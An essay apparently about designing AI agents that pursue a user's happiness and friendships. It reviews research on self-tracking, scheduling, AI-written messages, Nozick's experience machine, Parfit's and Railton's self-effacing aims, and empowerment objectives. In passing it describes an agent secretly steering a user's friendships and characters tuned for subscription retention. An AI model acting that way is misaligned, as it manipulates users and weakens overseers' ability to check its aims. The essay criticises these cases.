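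The finding about aspiring is probably more useful to Mara's designer. Mara says openly that she wants more enjoyment and purpose, and this evidence gives no reason to talk her out of it. A nightly happiness score with a target beside it seems riskier, because it could lead her to treat an ordinary evening as a failure.

### Counting, scheduling and paying

People also keep count of enjoyable things without asking themselves how they feel. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments by Jordan Etkin, a professor there. In the first, 105 students coloured in shapes for ten minutes. Those who were told their running total coloured more shapes, but they did so less creatively and enjoyed it less.

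Etkin then gave pedometers to 95 students. Some had accepted an offer to wear one and could see their steps. The others wore one with its cover taped shut and believed they were testing its comfort. The students who could see their steps walked farther but enjoyed walking less, although nearly everyone who was offered a visible count had chosen to have one. In a repeat with 100 people, Etkin told some to look only if they wanted to, and 71% of these later said they had checked regularly. By the end of the day, people who could see their steps were less happy and satisfied than those who could not.

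The remaining experiments were about reading, and two of them help to explain the effect. In one, with 310 readers, a running page count reduced enjoyment unless Etkin had introduced the reading as useful and educational. In the other, some of the 236 readers had to hold an eight-digit number in mind. They read less but enjoyed it just as much, so distraction alone cannot explain the harm. Etkin concluded that a count draws people's attention to their output, which makes a pleasure feel like a job. Readers who had seen a count also read less once it stopped.

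A count may work differently when the activity is hard. In *Self-tracking in effortful activities* (2020), Jin, Halvari and colleagues argued that people learn about their ability from a tally of solved problems but not from a tally of coloured shapes. They gave 226 online participants difficult maths problems, with or without a running score. The score raised women's average enjoyment from 4.17 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale. Men's fell from 4.84 to 4.29, but that drop could have been due to chance.

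The researchers thought the women were pleased to see how well they were doing because they had underestimated themselves. In a further experiment, with word puzzles, they told some people beforehand that they had outperformed 90% of participants. Women who were told this got no extra enjoyment from the score, which suggests that confidence matters more than sex. Solving puzzles for a researcher is a little like playing chess, though not much like a Sunday walk, so Mara might enjoy watching her rating climb if she had thought she was getting worse.

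Jain, Pradhan and colleagues, in *Self-quantification and consumer well-being* (2024), pooled 88 studies of self-tracking with 42,102 participants. Tracking was associated with higher wellbeing overall, although worse body image and lower self-esteem offset some of the benefit. This is compatible with Etkin's finding, because the pooled studies covered many kinds of wellbeing, including mental health and sleep, as well as enjoyment of the activity. A man who counts his steps may enjoy each walk slightly less but still be glad that he walked all year.

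Scheduling can also make leisure feel like work. Tonietto and Malkoc ran 13 studies for *The Calendar Mindset* (2016). In the first, 68 students imagined going for frozen yogurt with a friend. Some imagined arranging it two days ahead, and others imagined bumping into the friend and going at once. They then rated how much the outing felt like a commitment and a chore. On a nine-point scale, the planned outing averaged 5.04 and the spontaneous one 3.44. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because an arrangement is a commitment, but the planned outing also scored higher on "chore" alone, at 4.03 against 2.85. A later study found a smaller difference for an outing that took place every week, as Mara's chess does.

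Tonietto and Malkoc tested whether people simply like surprises by asking 163 students to imagine one of three versions of an outing with friends and rate how much they looked forward to it. The spontaneous version averaged 5.42 and the one with a fixed time 4.92. The third version, in which the friends agreed to meet at some point during a free afternoon without setting a time, averaged 5.28, about as high as the spontaneous one. Fixing a time, rather than planning itself, therefore seems to make people look forward to the outing less. Fixing a time made no difference to how people felt about getting a car washed, which was already a chore.

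In 11 of the 13 studies, people only imagined the activity, so their answers may reflect their beliefs about scheduling. In the other two, which used real activities, people enjoyed a fun video slightly less when they had scheduled it, and students enjoyed a coffee break less when they had fixed a time than when they had planned it roughly (6.48 against 7.57). None of the comparisons covers cases where the activity never takes place. A chess evening that feels a little like an appointment is better than no chess evening, and Tonietto and Malkoc accept that scheduling makes people more likely to do what they planned.

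Schooler and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Deci, Koestner and Ryan for the finding that activities lose some of their appeal when people do them for an outside reward such as money. They suggest that happiness could act as such a reward. Someone who goes to a concert to become happier, they argue, is no longer going mainly for the music. They did not test this analogy, and it may not hold, because the pleasure of a concert comes from listening to the music, while a fee has nothing to do with it.

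Jin and colleagues cite the same review for a different point, that people enjoy an activity more when something about it makes them feel competent. A number on a screen might therefore affect enjoyment the way a wage does or the way a compliment does, depending on what the person learns from it.

### Trying to sleep

Insomnia is a familiar example of effort that backfires, and a treatment called paradoxical intention makes use of this. A therapist asks the patient to lie in bed in the dark and try to stay awake, so the patient has no reason to strain for sleep or keep checking whether it has come. If patients fall asleep sooner this way, effort and checking were probably part of what kept them awake. This would not show that people can't pursue sleep deliberately, because the patients know the exercise is meant to help them sleep.

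The evidence on tracking sleep is mixed. Jain and colleagues describe studies in which self-tracking reduced bedtime procrastination and made sleep more efficient. They also list a study in which young people rated their wellbeing lower after using sleep apps, and another that found no significant difference in sleep between people who used such apps and people who didn't. Mara's agent can help her without settling this, by using the watch's data to decide when to dim the lights but not showing her a score every morning.

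### When pursuing happiness goes well

Much of this research took place in the United States, and the pattern changes elsewhere. Ford, Dmitrieva and colleagues (2015), in *Culture Shapes Whether the Pursuit of Happiness Predicts Higher or Lower Well-Being*, gave a shortened version of the questionnaire on valuing happiness to 786 people, most of them students. In the United States, people who valued happiness more had lower wellbeing, with a correlation of −0.26. In Germany the correlation was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of 91. People who valued happiness more had higher wellbeing in Russia, with a correlation of 0.31, and in Japan and Taiwan combined, with a correlation of 0.25.

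Ford and colleagues think the difference lies in what people pursue. In Russia and East Asia, but not in the United States or Germany, people who valued happiness more were also more likely to define it in terms of friends, family and helping others. The survey cannot show that valuing happiness had any effect in any of these countries, and the shortened questionnaire was not very reliable. But the results count against a general law that people lose happiness by seeking it.

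What people pursue may matter within a country too. Schooler and colleagues report Kasser and Ryan's finding that people who made wealth a central goal were more anxious and depressed than others. Those people were also more likely to have had troubled childhoods, so their unhappiness may have come before their interest in money.

Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, surveyed 683 people in French-speaking Belgium with two questionnaires. High scores on the original questionnaire, about valuing happiness, again went with lower wellbeing. The other questionnaire measured prioritizing positivity, which includes agreeing with the statement "I structure my day to maximize my happiness." People who scored high on this one were more satisfied with their lives and had fewer symptoms of depression. This is some evidence against the paradox of hedonism, because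 structuring one's day to maximize happiness is a very direct way of pursuing it. Hansenne acknowledges that the cause may run the other way, since people may need to be fairly happy, and free to choose what they do, before they can arrange their days like this.

At least one attempt to repeat the original finding had mixed results. Hansenne describes a study of children and teenagers in which those who valued happiness more had more symptoms of depression. Among the teenagers, however, valuing happiness was not linked to how happy they said they were.

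Some experiments have also made people happier. Ford and colleagues cite trials of gratitude exercises and of loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise wishing others well. Zerwas and Ford cite research in which people who spent money on someone else were happier than those who spent it on themselves. All three practices direct attention to other people, as Mill recommended. But someone who keeps a gratitude diary because she has read that it works is still pursuing her own happiness, much as Sidgwick thought a sensible person could.

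### Sorting the evidence by how pursuit spoils a good

Pursuing a good can spoil it through attention, motive, what the recipient believes, or the use of a poor proxy for the good. The evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

| Evidence | What it supports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Schooler and colleagues, music | Attention | Moving a slider was enough to lower reported happiness |
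| Schooler and colleagues, New Year's Eve | Attention or a poor stand-in, weakly | People who prepared for longer may have watched more closely for results, or put their time into the wrong things |
| Mauss and colleagues | Attention, when it includes judgement | The women tried harder during both films, but felt worse only where they could blame themselves |
| Zerwas and colleagues | Attention, when it includes judgement | Low wellbeing went with judging one's happiness and hardly at all with wanting it |
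| Etkin's experiments | Attention and motive | A count did harm when people were reading for fun, but not when they were reading to learn |
| Tonietto and Malkoc | Motive, weakly | A fixed time made leisure feel like an obligation |
| Research on rewards | Motive | People come to see the activity as something they do for the reward |
| Paradoxical intention | Attention, if it works | The patient's wish to sleep stays the same, and only the effort and checking stop |
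| Ford and colleagues | A poor stand-in | The same wish went with different results where people understood happiness differently |
| Hansenne | None directly | Planning for happiness went with higher wellbeing |

The evidence about motive concerns whether an activity feels like work, not whether a person cares about a friend for the friend's own sake. Nobody in these studies was trying to be a good friend, and counting steps does not make a walk any less genuine.

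None of the studies tested the effect of a recipient's belief about how a good came about, because the participants were listening, reading, walking or celebrating for their own enjoyment. The case against letting an agent write Mara's message about her friend's mother therefore still rests on what people think friendship is. An experimenter could test part of it by telling the friend whether Mara or an agent wrote the message.

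## Asking whether the problem carries over when someone else does the pursuing

Almost everyone in those experiments was trying to enjoy something themselves, whereas Mara's agent would do the pursuing for her. People have long done this for one another. Hosts want their guests to have fun, parents want their children to make friends, matchmakers want strangers to fall in love, and game designers want players to lose track of time. They often succeed, so some of the trouble with pursuing a by-product good must go away when one person pursues it and another enjoys it.

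### What a host can take off a guest's mind

Paying attention to whether people are enjoying themselves is the easiest part of the problem to hand to someone else. A host who chooses the guests and the music and watches the room all evening may enjoy the party less, but her guests can listen to one another. Game designers pursue other people's enjoyment about as directly as anyone could. They watch strangers play unfinished levels, note where they get bored, and move the monsters, while the player thinks only about the game.

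In Etkin's pedometer study, too, the harm came from seeing the count, so an agent could probably measure a lot about Mara's evenings if it didn't show her the numbers. But unlike a guest, Mara gave the agent its instructions, so she may sit down at the chessboard wondering whether Thursdays have improved yet.

Motives are harder to delegate. Suppose a mother invites a classmate round because she wants her son to have a friend, and the boys become friends because they both like trains. Her motive does no harm, because their friendship doesn't depend on it. But if she also writes her son's thank-you letter to his grandmother, the grandmother gets a charming letter, while the boy is no more grateful than before and has missed ten minutes of having to think about the present. Sidgwick's bored man came to care about his work by doing it, and he probably wouldn't have if he had sent someone else.

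The grandmother's beliefs still matter. She reads the letter as a sign of what her grandson feels, and when he delegates the writing, she can be wrong about who wrote it as well as about what he feels. If she finds out who wrote it, she will be less pleased with it.

A poor measure of a goal may do more damage when someone else pursues the goal for us. If Mara filled her own week with half-hour drinks, she would notice that they were dull, but an AI agent that only counts evenings would keep booking them. People make the same mistake when they pursue these goods for others. A father who wants his daughter to love music may end up counting her exam certificates, and a studio that tracks hours played can produce a game that people feel compelled to play but don't much like.

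### Making strangers close on purpose

Psychologists have tried something like matchmaking in the classroom. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*, Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997) paired students who did not know each other and tried to make them feel close within 45 minutes. They gave some pairs three sets of increasingly personal questions, which both partners answered in turn. An early question asks whom the students would most like as a dinner guest, and a late one asks when they last cried in front of another person. Other pairs made small talk about topics such as the advantages of artificial Christmas trees.

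Afterwards, the students rated on seven-point scales how close they felt to their partners. Pairs with the personal questions averaged 4.06 and pairs with small talk averaged 3.25, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. The researchers had told both groups that their task was to get close, so the conversations explain the difference, not the aim.

In a second experiment, Aron and colleagues matched some pairs so that they did not disagree about anything important to them, and deliberately mismatched others. The researchers also told some pairs that they expected them to like each other. Neither the matching nor the stated expectation had a detectable effect on closeness.

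In a third experiment, which bears most directly on the paradox, the researchers told some of the 69 pairs that their task was to get close and told the others only that this was a study of interaction. Pairs in both groups ended up about equally close. Stating the goal seemed to help introverts, who ended up much less close than extraverts when nobody mentioned closeness but about as close when it was the task. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but it gives no sign that openly pursuing closeness reduces it.

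These results count heavily against putting the feeling of closeness in Elster's strict class, because the researchers produced it on purpose in participants who knew what they were doing. They are weaker evidence about friendship as a whole. Asked by their own paper whether this is real closeness, Aron and colleagues answer "Yes and no." They think the feeling resembles the closeness of ordinary relationships, but doubt that 45 minutes produces loyalty or commitment. About seven weeks after the third experiment, they had information on 58 pairs, of whom 57% had talked again and 35% had done something together. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these classmates would have done so anyway.

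Someone who still put friendship in the strict class could reply that the questions only got people to pay attention to each other, and any friendship grew out of that attention. This is probably true, but an AI agent could suggest a good question as easily as a psychologist could.

### Whether to tell people about the plan

Aron's students knew they were following someone's instructions, but Mara's agent could work without telling anyone. Suppose it books a quiet restaurant because people confide more in quiet rooms. If it tells Mara why, she may spend dinner waiting for somebody to confide. If it hides the reason, it is steering her friendships in ways she can't see or refuse, which is manipulation even if she likes the results. She will also wrongly attribute how the evening went to how close she and her friend have become.

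Telling her may do less harm than it seems. Openness did no detectable harm in Aron's third experiment, and Mara doesn't need an explanation at dinner. She could agree in March that the agent should prefer quiet restaurants and have forgotten about it by June. Guests know that a host planned the seating, and few dwell on it. Openness does the most harm when a plan works only in secret, as with the chess hints. Telling Mara about those would spoil her pleasure in winning, though the hints had already undermined the win itself.

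Her consent doesn't cover her friend, who has not asked anyone's software to help her confide. The friend probably wouldn't mind if the agent picked a quiet restaurant, but she might mind if it chose a list of topics to make her open up.

A recent version of Aron's procedure shows how much can depend on what people believe. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany exchanged written answers with a partner. The researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand, some from real students and some from a language model that they had told to invent six students. Most of the participants thought they were dealing with another student in real time.

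When the questions were personal and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). This is probably because the invented students disclosed more about themselves. When the researchers said the partner was an AI, average closeness fell from 4.17 to 3.72, and they found no clear sign that the drop depended on who had written the answers. Believing the partner was human therefore accounted for some of the closeness, but not most of it. Some participants felt close to a person who did not exist, and learned the truth by email after the study ended. It is hard to say whether they were worse off in the meantime.

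### Being happy and mistaken

In a 1974 thought experiment, the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved by someone they love. Once connected, they would not remember having plugged in. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life. If wellbeing depends only on how life feels from the inside, people should plug in for their own sake. Nozick thought contact with reality also matters to people.

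Most people refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers in which 84% turned the machine down, and one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven in which 71% did. But some refuse for reasons other than valuing reality. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to people outside, which is a good reason to stay but doesn't concern their own wellbeing.

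People may also just prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked 72 students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. Among those told nothing about their life outside, 54% wanted to leave, compared with only 13% of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% figure, which exaggerates the students' preference for illusion.

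Two other versions are closer to the situation of Mara's agent. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. An agent that secretly brightens Mara's evenings with real friends is more like the pill than the machine. Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half their life in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. Designers also choose for strangers, so it would be worrying if people trade away the truth more readily for someone else. However, Weijers changed several details at once, so we can't tell from his result which of them mattered.

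In all these versions, people have to give up pleasure to get the truth. The philosopher Shelly Kagan removed that trade-off by imagining a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them were pretending for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than one that felt the same but in which the love was real. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports a survey in which over 90% of respondents chose the real life for a stranger when two lives were equally pleasant. But respondents could not answer that the lives were equally good, so the figure is weak evidence of how strongly they felt.

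In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) found that people judging whether someone is happy or doing well rely far more on the person's state of mind than on outside circumstances. Deception affects their judgements of whether someone has a good life more than their judgements of whether that person is happy.

All this suggests that most people value the truth to some degree but would not give up everything else for it. That may be enough for a designer, because an agent can usually arrange much the same evening openly. The objection to manipulation also does not depend on Nozick being right, because a hidden plan takes a decision away from Mara even if it leaves her no worse off.

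### Messages that an AI helped to write

Mara's message about her friend's mother raises the same difficulty on a small scale, and researchers have tested similar cases. In an early experiment, Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei (2023) asked 208 people to imagine a friend called Taylor. The participants wrote to Taylor about a situation involving advice, support or a birthday, according to The Lantern, Ohio State University's student newspaper. Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that participants thought Taylor had made less effort if AI had helped with a message to them. They reacted similarly if another person had helped, according to the university's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023). They apparently objected to Taylor handing over the work, whether to AI or to another person.

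The reaction seems to have persisted as AI writing has become more familiar. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants. Participants thought worse of people for using AI to write love letters, apologies or wedding vows than for using it to write computer code or a schedule. They saw the sender as less caring even when the sender had finished the message personally, gave good reasons for using AI and was honest about it.

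Another experiment supports Liu's suggestion that the machine isn't the main problem. In *The illusion of empathy* (2025), people rated how authentic a supportive message seemed, then rated it again after learning its source. Ratings rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when the source was a friend and fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when it was an AI. They fell almost as far, from 3.80 to 2.15, when it was a stranger, so a human source wasn't enough to make the message seem authentic.

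One explanation is that people treat a message as evidence about its sender. A thoughtful apology normally takes some remorse and some time, so it is evidence of both. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers inferred less about a sender's moral character from apologies and other messages when these were labeled as AI-assisted.

But messages rarely carry such a label. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, which in one version was a thank-you from a close friend. People who learned that a chatbot had written the whole email rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than people who learned that Alex had written it. People who were told nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who learned that Alex had written it. Even people who had just read that the email might be AI-generated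 rated Alex as though the chance were only about one in five, although 46% of the participants had used such tools for messages in the previous two weeks. The data are from late 2024, and people may be warier now.

The results give Mara an incentive to use the agent and not mention it, though she might feel guilty. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, written by the researchers, describes five experiments in which people said they would feel guilty about presenting AI-written messages to loved ones as their own. Like most of this research, those experiments used imagined situations. A friend of twenty years knows a great deal more about Mara and might forgive a message that would count heavily against Alex.

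### Which part the agent takes over

Help with writing doesn't always lower people's opinion of the writer. Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, had 1,637 people play a game in which they could earn money by trusting each other. Players who wrote their messages with predictive text finished sooner, and their partners trusted them about as much as players who wrote without it, even when the partners learned about the help. Messages in such a game only have to persuade a partner to cooperate, and partners don't read them for signs of affection.

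AI can also help people with something they still do themselves. *Human 2.0?* (2026), a review of research on AI and wellbeing, describes a randomized trial in which people replying to someone in distress received suggestions as they wrote. They expressed more empathy than those without suggestions, especially if they had found it difficult at first, and the researchers saw no sign that they relied on the tool too much. Expressing empathy is not the same as feeling it, but some people feel a lot of empathy and don't know what to say.

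Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. A common defence in them was that the feeling was the sender's own and the AI only helped with the words. One Reddit user knew they were sorry but could not say so without sounding defensive. Wang and Luppi distinguish the work of having a feeling, which nobody can do for someone else, from the work of putting it into words, which people can easily hand over. The two overlap, because choosing the words means thinking about how a partner will take them, so the AI ends up interpreting the partner too. If the sender hides the AI's help, the couple becomes what Wang and Luppi call a "covert triad", a relationship with a third participant that only one partner knows about. Some partners who found out saw care and effort, while others thought the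 sender had handed off something they should have said themselves.

People seem more comfortable when the AI gives advice and the person does the writing. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had used AI this way. They often saw asking AI for advice as a sign of care, and one daughter was moved to learn that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. Many said they turned to AI only when they had run out of ideas, which may be why it looked like effort rather than a way to avoid it. But the interviewees all used AI this way themselves, so they had reason to think well of it.

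Delegation spoils a good when the agent takes over the part where a person would show or develop a motive the good requires, or when the good depends on someone staying ignorant. It does little harm when the agent does something anyone could have done, such as hanging thicker curtains or finding a free evening.

On this view, Mara's agent can tell her that her friend's mother is in hospital, but it shouldn't compose and send the message. If she is stuck because she's afraid of saying the wrong thing, it could ask what she remembers about the mother and leave her to write it down. Her friend could hear about that help without feeling cheated. Even a reminder takes a little away, since part of the pleasure of a birthday call is that somebody remembered, but people have long kept birthdays in diaries and their friends don't seem to mind.

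## Choosing what the system aims at: direct, indirect and self-effacing objectives

Deciding which tasks to leave to Mara does not settle what her agent should aim at in the tasks it keeps. When two friends invite her out on the same evening, the agent could accept whichever invitation will do more for her friendships, or follow a rule of accepting whichever came first. Philosophers have long argued over a similar choice that people face, and some think a person can be right about what is worth having and still do badly by aiming at it.

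### Aims that go badly for the people who hold them

In *Reasons and Persons*, the English philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if trying to achieve its aims makes people achieve them less well. He sets aside failures due to incompetence, such as a thief who steals for gain and keeps getting caught. In the cases that interest him, the person never chooses badly, and the harm comes from being disposed to pursue the theory's aims.

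One example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She works so hard that she collapses with exhaustion and is depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would work less only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. So even if happiness is all that matters for Kate, she is better off with a desire that sometimes makes her unhappy.

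A theory is self-effacing, in Parfit's terms, if the people who accept it would do best by its own standard if they believed something else. He imagines a world in which nobody can lie convincingly. Self-interested people there would gain by becoming trustworthy, because others would then make agreements with them. To become trustworthy, they might have to believe that it is rational to keep a promise even at a loss. They could pay hypnotists to give them this belief, but the hypnotists would also have to make them forget the visit, since few people could keep the belief if they remembered paying for it.

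Parfit argues that neither feature shows that a theory is false, because a theory can be true without being useful to believe. But the two features call for different remedies. Kate needs a motive besides happiness and can know why she has it, while the hypnotized people have to forget their original aim. The term "self-effacing aim" can cover both the hypnotized people's case and milder ones, in which agents best achieve an aim by not consulting it when they act.

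### What recalculating costs a friend

In *Restrictive Consequentialism* (1986), Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan describe benefits that people lose by calculating whether to secure them. Being a reliable friend is probably one of these benefits, and a person can lose it without ever miscalculating, as some invented figures show.

Ben has lunch with his friend Ruth on 50 Tuesdays a year. Each lunch is worth 10 points to the two of them together. On ten of those Tuesdays, Ben gets a better offer, worth 14 points. Being able to count on Ben is worth another 3 points a week to Ruth, because she can plan around the lunches and save up her troubles for them. This includes the weeks when no better offer comes.

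| | Ben always goes | Ben decides afresh each week |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary Tuesdays | 400 | 400 |
| 10 Tuesdays with a better offer | 100 | 140 |
| Ruth can count on him | 150 | 0 |
| Total for the year | 650 | 540 |

Ben gains 40 points by deciding afresh but loses 150. He would gain overall only if Ruth valued his reliability at less than 0.8 points a week.

Ben might reply that he should count Ruth's trust when he does his sums. That would stop him from skipping lunch for a gain of 4 when she would find out and trust him less, but not on a Tuesday when he could pretend to have a cold. Ruth's trust also depends on what he would do on those Tuesdays, which she can probably guess after enough years.

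An agent that replanned Mara's week every night would put her in Ben's position, possibly without her noticing. If all her friends had such agents, no plan between them would be firm until the evening it was for. Parfit calls a theory collectively self-defeating when its aims are achieved less well because several people pursue them, and this looks like an example.

### Keeping the aim in the background

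In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1984) describes how someone might keep an overall aim without considering it in every decision. His simplest case is a tennis player whose obsession with winning is making him play worse. When he follows a coach's advice to devote himself to the game and think less about results, he plays better and enjoys the game more for its own sake. He never has to hide from himself that he wants to win, and he would have dropped the new approach if his results had got worse.

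Railton's "sophisticated hedonist" pursues happiness much as Sidgwick recommended, mostly without thinking about that aim. Railton adds what he calls a counterfactual condition. The hedonist often acts for the sake of a friend or the work, but he would act differently if doing so were incompatible with the happiest life he could lead.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by how much good they do, can have motives with the same structure. Railton compares two husbands. John looks after his wife, Anne, because he thinks people should help when they are well placed to, and he knows her needs better than anyone. Juan looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks Juan about the needier people he could be helping, he answers that the world is better when people can have marriages like his. He would try to live differently if he came to think his life was morally indefensible.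 Anne might be hurt to overhear John, but Railton sees no reason why Juan's words should sadden Linda.

Juan and Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she sounds low, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her, although he knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to charity. Railton says the trip is the wrong act by a consequentialist standard, but Juan may be right to keep the character that leads him to make it. If he were the kind of person who would send the money instead, he would be less devoted to Linda, and he might become cynical and do less good over his life.

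### Four objectives for an agent

These models suggest four things that developers could train or instruct Mara's agent to do:

1. Maximize the good case by case. The agent predicts how each available action would affect the good and takes the best one, as Ben does.
2. Follow fixed rules. Developers choose the rules for their effects, and the agent applies them without working out the effects itself.
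3. Act from a trained character. The agent responds to particular things, such as a promise or a friend's illness, as a person who cared about them would. Juan is the model.
4. Preserve or enlarge the person's options. The agent aims at what Mara is able to do and leaves the choice to her.

Part of the case against the first objective rests on human weaknesses that software may not share. Railton mentions emergencies that leave no time to deliberate, a timid employee who loses his nerve if he thinks about whether to ask for a raise, and a tightrope walker who must not reflect on the value of concentrating. An agent can compare a thousand ways of dimming Mara's lights without losing its nerve or keeping her awake, so case-by-case maximizing seems fine for her sleep. But a faster calculator than Ben would have let Ruth down just as often, because the harm to her had nothing to do with how hard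 he found it to calculate.

*The Alienation Objection*, an article on utilitarianism.net, describes another defence of direct aims. On this "subsumption" view, wanting the most good can simply consist in caring about particular people and things, without also caring about an abstract total. That might make John sound warmer, but it would not help Ben, who can be very fond of Ruth and still reopen the question every Tuesday.

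The rule "Never cancel on a friend to accept a better offer" would have saved Ben 110 points a year, and an overseer could easily check whether an agent had followed it. But the rule would also require him to go to lunch on the Tuesday when an ambulance takes his daughter to hospital. Developers can add exceptions, but only for situations they think of. Railton also objects that the best rules for everyone to follow can have terrible results when other people are not following them. An agent that always held Mara to the first invitation she accepted would serve her well if her friends' agents did the same. If they did not, she would keep turning down other plans for evenings that her friends later cancelled.

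A trained character handles the hospital case better, because a man who cares about both his daughter and Ruth goes to the ward and rings Ruth from the corridor. But character also has a drawback, which Parfit illustrates with a story about two people on an island. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and uses them to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, and they both die. Parfit says it was rational for him to acquire the disposition but not to act on it that day. For a designer, this means that a character that does well on average can still produce unacceptable acts, so somebody needs the power to step in.

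Developers may have more control over an agent's motives than parents have over their own. Parfit remarks that outcomes might be better if a mother's love for her child switched off whenever several strangers' lives were at stake, but that human love can't work like this. Developers might be able to train such an exception into an agent. But people who knew about the exception would rely on the agent a little less, and each further exception would bring the agent closer to deciding case by case.

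### Whether the aim behind the character shows

An agent with a trained character still exists because a company wanted something. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that moving an aim into the background does not solve Railton's problem. In their view, relationships differ in the conditions that govern them as well as in people's motives. A man who would leave a friend as soon as the friendship stopped serving the general good has an odd sort of friendship, even if he never thinks about the general good when they are together.

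Railton had part of an answer to this. He points out that nearly all commitments are conditional, and that people drift apart when one of them moves away or changes. A critic would have to show that Juan's particular condition would destroy his marriage. In a footnote, Railton grants that it probably matters what a commitment depends on.

That concession seems right, but it raises a problem for commercial agents. Linda can live with a husband who would change his life if he thought it was wrong, but Mara might feel differently about an agent whose attentiveness depended on her opening the app every day. The condition could also affect how the agent behaves while users still meet it. Suppose a company trains several versions of a kind, attentive character and each month keeps the version whose users are least likely to cancel. Over a year, the character would probably become kind in whatever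 ways keep people subscribed, even if no version ever took the cancellation rate into account.

### Checking an aim that the system does not consult

An agent is harder to oversee when it serves an aim without considering that aim when deciding what to do. If an agent maximizes case by case, overseers can look up the quantity it is increasing and compare its forecasts with what happened. With an agent that acts from a trained character, they may ask why it suggested dinner with Ruth and learn that Ruth has seemed low. That explanation may be accurate, but it does not tell them whether a year of such suggestions has been good for Mara's friendships.

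Parfit's hypnotized people are worse off because, once they have forgotten why they acquired their new belief, they cannot notice when it stops being useful. He adds that if a whole society changed its beliefs this way, it would also have to hide the process from future historians.

Software does not require this kind of forgetting, because the developers and the system are separate. The developers can hold the aim, write down why they expect a certain character to serve it, and periodically review whether it does. In effect, they apply Juan's counterfactual condition on the agent's behalf. The reviews need some measure of how Mara's friendships are going, which brings back the problem with proxies, but reviewing a measure twice a year puts less pressure on it than having an agent try to raise it every day.

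The developers can also publish the aim. Some philosophers hold that ethical theories must meet a publicity condition, roughly that people can always recognize the true theory and spread it openly without violating it. Railton rejects this condition because it would exempt the act of spreading a theory from judgement by its consequences. Even if Railton is right about ethical theories, a company that hid its aim from Mara would be manipulating her, just as an agent with a hidden plan would.

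### Measuring what a person can do

The fourth objective is attractive because the agent does not need to know what is good for Mara, or even what she wants. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that fulfilling people's intentions is not a safe goal, because a powerful system can change what people intend. In their simple simulations, an AI system could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They conclude that developers should make preserving human agency a separate objective.

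The usual measure of what an agent can do is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the greatest influence that a series of actions could have on the state of the world a given number of steps later:

Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is the series of actions, S′ is the later state, and the maximum is over every way of choosing the actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state.

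Suppose Mara has a free evening and could go to choir, ring a friend, read or take a walk, each with a different and certain result. Her choice determines which of four outcomes happens, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If her agent arranges things so that she ends up at the same dinner whatever she does, her empowerment is zero. It is also zero if a dice roll determines which of the four outcomes happens, because empowerment counts only the variety that depends on her choice.

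This maximum is hard to calculate in realistic settings, so researchers often use effective empowerment, the same quantity calculated for how a person actually behaves.

### Training language models to empower people

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants, which suggest the next stretch of a program while a person types. Their shortcut was to treat uncertainty about a person's next action as an upper limit on that action's influence. A person who is typing something entirely predictable therefore has very little effective empowerment, so an assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the person has a real decision to make.

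To train such an assistant, Ellis and colleagues took finished programs, picked a random point in each and had a language model estimate how likely the text after that point was. They then trained the assistant to reproduce the longest stretch that satisfied this condition:

−log₂ p(stretch | text so far) < η

The threshold η sets how cautious the assistant is. In the main simulations it was 0.32, so a stretch ended before its overall probability fell below about 80%. In the study with people it was 4, which allowed stretches with a probability as low as 1 in 16.

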